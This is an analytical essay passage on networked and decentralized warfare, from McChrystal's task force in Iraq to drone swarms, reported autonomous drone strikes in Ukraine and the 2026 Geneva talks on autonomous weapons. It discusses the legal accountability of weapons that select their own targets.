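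Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, describes the change using interviews with McChrystal and other commanders. The Pentagon had built the force for hostage rescue and occasional precise raids. It was secretive, and decisions came from the top. Its new enemy, al-Qaeda in Iraq, was a web of networks that depended on many mid-level managers to run its bomb factories, finances, communications and arms supplies. Capturing a few top leaders did little to stop it.

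McChrystal made two main changes. He brought the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other intelligence agencies into a joint organization with the raiding teams. According to LobeLog's *Management by McChrystal*, whenever possible he also let the commander closest to the action decide whether to launch a raid, so the request no longer had to travel up and down a long chain of command.

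The force then worked in a repeating cycle. It identified a target, located him, and captured or killed him. Analysts gathered information from the phones, documents and prisoners the team brought back, and passed it to the next team. In remarks quoted by the blog Isegoria, McChrystal said his men could eventually complete this cycle three times in one night, with the second and third raids against people they had not known about earlier that evening.

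Shultz's figures show how quickly the pace rose, and what happened to violence in Iraq over the same period:

| Date | Task force raids | Violent incidents per week, all Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 18 a month | around 600 |
| August–September 2006 | 300 a month | more than 1,400 |
| Summer 2007 | about 300 a month | nearly 1,800 |
| 2009 | two or three a night | fewer than 200 by the end of the year |

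In two years, raids increased almost seventeenfold while violence more than doubled, and violence kept rising for most of another year. The raids may still have been working, since killing and capturing al-Qaeda in Iraq's managers faster than the group can replace them takes time to have an effect. McChrystal said his team commanders could see the group "cracking" by the end of 2006, when violence was still rising.

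But a lot else changed before violence fell. The United States sent 30,000 more troops and adopted a strategy of holding towns after clearing them. Sunni tribesmen, many of whom became known as the Sons of Iraq, turned against al-Qaeda in what the Americans called the Awakening. In Anbar, the western province where this began, weekly attacks fell from 450 in early January 2007 to about 150 four months later. Shultz quotes researchers who concluded that without the Sons of Iraq, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left.

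The main accounts of the task force's success come from its own commanders. They could cite intercepted messages and interrogations in which members of al-Qaeda in Iraq described their decline, but McChrystal acknowledged that there was no "finite target set" against which to measure the losses. A count of raids measures how active the force was, but not how often troops entered the wrong house or how many relatives of the dead and captured joined the insurgency. LobeLog's reviewer called the method "Effective But Counterproductive".

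Steve Niva, another critic, argues that people who attribute the new American way of war to drones have missed the more important change, the spread of networks as a form of organization. He calls the result *transnational shadow wars*, one of several terms that *Perfect War and its Contestation* lists for wars in which western governments avoid exposing their own soldiers. In Niva's account, the task force's methods later spread to Afghanistan and, more quietly, to Pakistan.

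McChrystal's task force fits poorly with Bousquet's objection to pooling information centrally in network-centric warfare. The force also pooled intelligence from many agencies, yet its local commanders gained authority. At least in this case, sharing intelligence did not lead to micromanagement. The result resembles the mixture of hierarchy and network that Arquilla and Ronfeldt recommended.

The task force may also have been unusually easy to decentralize. Most raids were small and could go ahead without much help from the others, so it largely avoided the hidden dependencies that Kramer thinks make decentralization dangerous for ordinary military units. An armoured division could not simply copy the task force, because its units depend more on one another.

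### Survival and victory

By the end of 2009, the Americans had reduced al-Qaeda in Iraq to what their commander, General Raymond Odierno, called the "irreducible minimum", at which a group can still carry out occasional attacks. In 2010, they and their Iraqi partners killed or captured 26 insurgent leaders, including the top two. The group survived, which supports Bousquet's view that such networks are very hard to destroy.

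But its recovery also depended on hierarchy and politics. A leadership council chose a new emir, or commander, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the group appointed a new war minister and a new chief of operations. It recruited among the Sons of Iraq, whom the government had treated badly. The government had planned to reward them with security jobs, but fewer than 10,000 of more than 90,000 got one. The last American troops left in December 2011, ending the task force's raids.

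The group, later known as Islamic State, went on to seize much of northern Iraq. In 2014 it took most of Mosul, the country's second largest city, in six days, routing 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police. Al-Baghdadi then declared himself caliph. The most successful jihadist force of the period had a ruler, ministers and territory, which is a serious counterexample to the idea that jihadists did best without a hierarchy. Scattered cells can't easily collect taxes, run courts and defend a front line, as a government has to.

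Holding territory also gave Islamic State's enemies something to attack. Iraqi forces, with American air support, retook Mosul in 2017, and the group lost its last territory in Syria in 2019. Its remaining members went back to fighting as scattered insurgents.

Al-Qaeda, similarly, carried out its most destructive attack when it had bases in Afghanistan and a leader who picked the targets, and it never managed another on that scale after it dispersed. Decentralization helped both groups survive defeats that would probably have destroyed a conventional army, but neither achieved its political aims by decentralizing.

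## Drone swarms and autonomous weapons

Bousquet lists swarming as the typical form of war in the chaoplexic regime, and drones seem well suited to it because an army can buy them cheaply and program them to follow simple rules. But writers use "swarm" both for a pattern of attack, in which dispersed units converge from many directions, strike and disperse again, and for a method of coordination, in which many units organize themselves from local cues. Either can occur without the other, since a general can order a converging attack by radio and self-organized units can search for survivors.

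### Ants and pulses

Ants are the standard example of this method of coordination. Many species leave a scented chemical called a pheromone on the ground as they walk to and from food, and other ants tend to follow the path that smells strongest.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this leads a colony to a short route without any ant comparing the paths. Ninety ants walk between a nest and some food, 45 on each of two paths, one twice as long as the other. An ant on the short path passes each point twice as often, so that path soon smells twice as strong. If the old scent evaporates and the ants choose again in proportion to the fresh scent, 60 take the short path and 30 the long one. The short path now smells four times as strong as the long one, so the next split is 72 and 18, and the one after that is 80 and 10.

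This is positive feedback, and it can also trap the colony on its current path. If an even shorter path opens later, it has no scent, so under this rule no ant would ever take it. Real ants sometimes wander off the trail, which gives them a chance of finding the shorter path.

Bousquet quotes a 1997 essay by Arquilla and Ronfeldt on how to attack. They wanted small, scattered forces to close in on an enemy from several directions, by moving or by firing from a distance, then separate and be ready to combine again. They called this "sustainable pulsing" and compared it to bees bringing down a large animal. Bousquet contrasts it with attacking in waves, and adds that troops who scatter after each pulse are harder to hit with modern precision weapons.

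Arquilla and Ronfeldt borrowed more from how bees attack than from how they coordinate, because bees have no general and the two wanted to keep one, with the "topsight" that no insect in a swarm has.

In the 2008 article, Bousquet reported that Alberts and Hayes expected fighting forces, "whether human or robotic" in his words, to become packs and swarms that could rearrange themselves. He also warned that chaoplexic warfare would depend more on "doctrinal and organizational commitments" than on any particular information technology. He reasoned that armies could use the same technology for opposite purposes, which implies that buying drones does not by itself decentralize an army.

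### Bousquet's later verdict

Bousquet revised *The Scientific Way of Warfare* in the summer of 2021, while the United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan. The 2022 edition extends his history to artificial intelligence, robotics and renewed great-power rivalry. He told E-International Relations in 2024 that chaoplexic principles still dominated military thinking "despite their patent failure to deliver the superiority promised" by their keenest supporters. The Pentagon stopped talking about network-centric warfare as the Iraq war went badly, but its counterinsurgency experts kept discussing networks and complex adaptive systems.

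Bousquet names three newer concepts that draw on the same ideas. Decision-centric warfare aims to let commanders decide faster and better than the enemy, and to make the enemy's decisions harder. Hyperwar is fighting in which artificial intelligence makes most decisions, at a speed people can't match. Mosaic warfare, developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is the most concrete of the three. A modern fighter carries both radar and missiles, so shooting it down removes both. Mosaic warfare would spread these functions over many cheaper craft and combine them differently for each mission, like tiles in a mosaic.

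Suppose five drones carry sensors and five carry missiles. If any sensor drone can guide any missile drone, there are 25 working pairs, and 16 remain after an enemy shoots down one drone of each type. But somebody has to choose the pairs, and typically a human commander sets the task while software assembles a force from whatever is available. A mosaic force could therefore be widely scattered and still belong to Bar-Yam's second type of network, in which a brain directs the muscles.

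The popularity of these concepts supports Bousquet's historical claim, because American planners kept drawing on complexity science even when it had not brought them victory. It does not show that decentralized forces perform better, which is the practical claim. Someone could still defend that claim by arguing, as Bousquet did in 2008, that the Pentagon never really decentralized.

Many commentators credited Ukraine's early successes against a larger Russian force to decentralized command. Bousquet called this "likely an overly simplistic analysis" because battlefield conditions keep changing. He thinks the commentators' eagerness to offer this explanation is a sign of how strongly chaoplexity shapes military thought.

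### Two attacks without a pilot

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Two 2026 reports from the war in Ukraine describe such weapons killing people.

The earlier attack took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and became public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard artificial intelligence and struck Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two deaths. The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in it, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) also treats it as a manufacturer's claim. The Ukrainian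 government has not confirmed it, and officially does not field weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

Journalists called the ten drones a swarm but didn't report whether the drones exchanged information. Ten drones searching the same field separately would look much the same to the soldiers below as a coordinated group. Several might also attack a single target, a waste that coordination would prevent.

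The evidence is better for an attack on July 6, 2026, when Russian drones hit a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage and found a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The computer held terrain images that helped the drone stay on course, and code showing what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognize. The specialists believe an operator chose the gas station in advance and left the drone to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank.

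These specialists work for one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. But its reporters saw two similar drones and photographed the computers inside. This makes the case much stronger than the one near Bakhmut.

The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, so they can't have been coordinating by radio. In principle they could have tracked one another with their cameras, but the investigators don't describe this. Russia also launched its drones at the city in waves, which Bousquet contrasts with swarming. Most likely these were separate weapons with similar instructions, flying at the same time.

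In this respect the Russian drones resemble Frederick the Great's infantry more than a colony of ants, though Bousquet does not make this comparison. Like Frederick's soldiers in battle, the drones could not receive new orders, so their operators had to load the plan before launch. Unlike the Prussians, the drones picked their own final targets. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even when its user relies on a plan fixed in advance, the oldest of Bousquet's methods.

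### Swarms in name

LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026), a Ukrainian introduction to the subject, counts drones as a swarm only if they cooperate, however many there are. Many attacks that people call swarms would not qualify. A contributor complains in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) that "swarm" is one of the most overused words of the war, and that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones, which fly long distances and explode on their targets.

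Ukraine's attack on Russian strategic bombers in June 2025 looked very much like a swarm from the ground. Cuer (2026), in *Du drone à l'essaim*, reconstructs the attack on one air base, where about twenty drones rose from a container, spread out among the parked aircraft and hit nearly ten of them. Ukrainian operators, however, coordinated the attack from a bunker about 1,900 kilometres away. The drones converged on their targets, as in the first half of Arquilla and Ronfeldt's pulse, but they could not disperse for another attack because they destroyed themselves on impact.

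The Ukrainian army now also uses software that lets one person manage a group of cargo drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one only in the last minutes. The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. This coordination is useful, but the software achieves it through a shared plan, much as an air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart.

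The American company Auterion has demonstrated a drone attack at a farm in Maryland, with an old British tank as the target. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, describes five small drones flying towards the tank in a V. The operator used the picture from the lead drone to select five spots on the tank, then pressed one button. Each drone flew the last 200 metres on its own, following its spot, and hit the tank with a chalk charge. The drones needed some coordination to fly in formation, but the operator had divided up the targets.

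Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. The claim about Ukraine is true if a swarm means a group that one person can direct. None of the systems described here clearly meets a stricter definition, in which the drones divide tasks among themselves and reassign them when one is lost. Armies may have such systems without publicizing them. Coordination and autonomy are separate capabilities, and the deadliest well-documented case, at Zaporizhzhia, seems to have involved autonomy without coordination.

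### One operator, many drones

Bousquet warned in 2008 that networks could help senior officers micromanage. It is a natural inference that this warning also applies to swarms. If one operator directs five drones that previously needed five pilots, one person makes choices that five people used to make. Bar-Yam's limit on what a single commander can process still applies, so the operator must either give the drones a simple task or leave the complicated part to software.

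Software can centralize decisions too. Drones running the same program will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas human pilots will probably make different ones. Such a force is physically dispersed, but very few people make its decisions. This may appeal to governments. Bousquet worried that a fully chaoplexic army might stop obeying the state, and a commander who distrusts junior officers may prefer machines that only follow their programming.

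The effect of drones on centralization also depends on who controls them. A battalion that plans its own drone flights needs less help from headquarters, even if one of its operators now does the work of several. Drones can therefore centralize decisions within a battalion while decentralizing them across the army.

### Jamming and speed

Drones that depend on a radio link are vulnerable to jamming. An army can protect the link, as Ukraine tries to do with its cargo drones, or automate more of the decisions on board the drone. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no link to jam. Bousquet foresaw that enemies would attack a network on which every unit relied, but extending that point to autonomous weapons is an inference from his work.

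Jamming does not always require a weapon that chooses its own target. According to Meduza, both sides have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, after an operator has picked the target. The drone can then still hit that target if the link fails during the last few hundred metres. The pressure for full autonomy is greatest when jamming begins before the operator can see the target. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders in this position may come to see removing humans as a practical necessity and do it before their governments agree.

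Bousquet complained that supporters of network-centric warfare neglected orientation in favour of "speed of execution of predetermined responses". His criticism applies more directly to autonomous weapons. A drone that has learned to recognize propane tanks, for example, can identify one in a fraction of a second, but it won't reconsider whether the tank is worth attacking when people are sheltering beside it.

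At Zaporizhzhia, the operators could take as long as they liked to choose a gas station before launch, so haste was probably not the problem. But they gave up the chance to see the people there and call off the attack. Speed matters more when machines respond to machines. Small Wars Journal describes a possible "flash crash" on the battlefield, in which one side's swarms lead the other to automate its defences, and the two systems escalate before anyone can intervene. This would be positive feedback of the kind complexity scientists study, but there is no known case of it so far.

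### Can a commander foresee what a swarm will do?

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take precautions, and to refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. To do any of this, they need some idea of what their weapons will hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that they can't have this with weapons based on machine learning, which can behave in "emergent" ways that their designers did not foresee. He adds that drone swarms spread a decision over many machines, while the law assumes that each attack comes from one decision. By his account, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright.

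Part of this argument comes from Bousquet, who holds that war is irreducibly unpredictable, but the legal conclusion is not his. The word "emergent" also has two meanings here. Complexity scientists use it for the behaviour of a whole group, which can be quite predictable, as when ants settle on the shorter path. Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses it for behaviour that surprises the designer, which even a single drone outside a swarm can produce.

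The law of war does not require exact prediction. Gunners can't predict precisely where an artillery shell will land, but they know roughly how far it may stray. Similarly, the rule x → 4x(1−x) is chaotic, but a number that starts between 0 and 1 always stays in that range. Alberts and Hayes defined control as keeping behaviour "within acceptable bounds". A swarm that can't leave a stretch of open sea containing only warships might therefore be lawful even if nobody could predict its movements. In a city the bounds are much harder to guarantee, because they depend on whether software can distinguish soldiers from civilians in conditions its designers may never have tested.

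Some lawyers reply that no new rules are necessary, because commanders remain responsible for whatever they launch and for the precautions they take beforehand. This argument is persuasive for Zaporizhzhia, because whoever sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city could foresee that civilians might be there, whatever the drone did in its last seconds. Kokhanovskyy's remark about the test near Bakhmut, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", also suggests that the main decision came before launch, when somebody chose the area.

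Castellanos-Jankiewicz answers that formal responsibility may not lead to a conviction. International criminal law requires intent, and the Russian operators "selected a target category, not a victim". If a drone flies without a link, there may also be no video or operator's log. His argument is strongest when a commander took reasonable precautions and the weapon still did something nobody expected. It may then be impossible to convict anyone, so he wants obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

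### The Geneva conference

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations.

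According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the countries agreed on November 21 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Decisions at the talks require consensus, so any one country can block them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the planned instrument has no settled legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Until governments agree on more, courts will have to judge autonomous attacks under existing law, including its requirement of intent.
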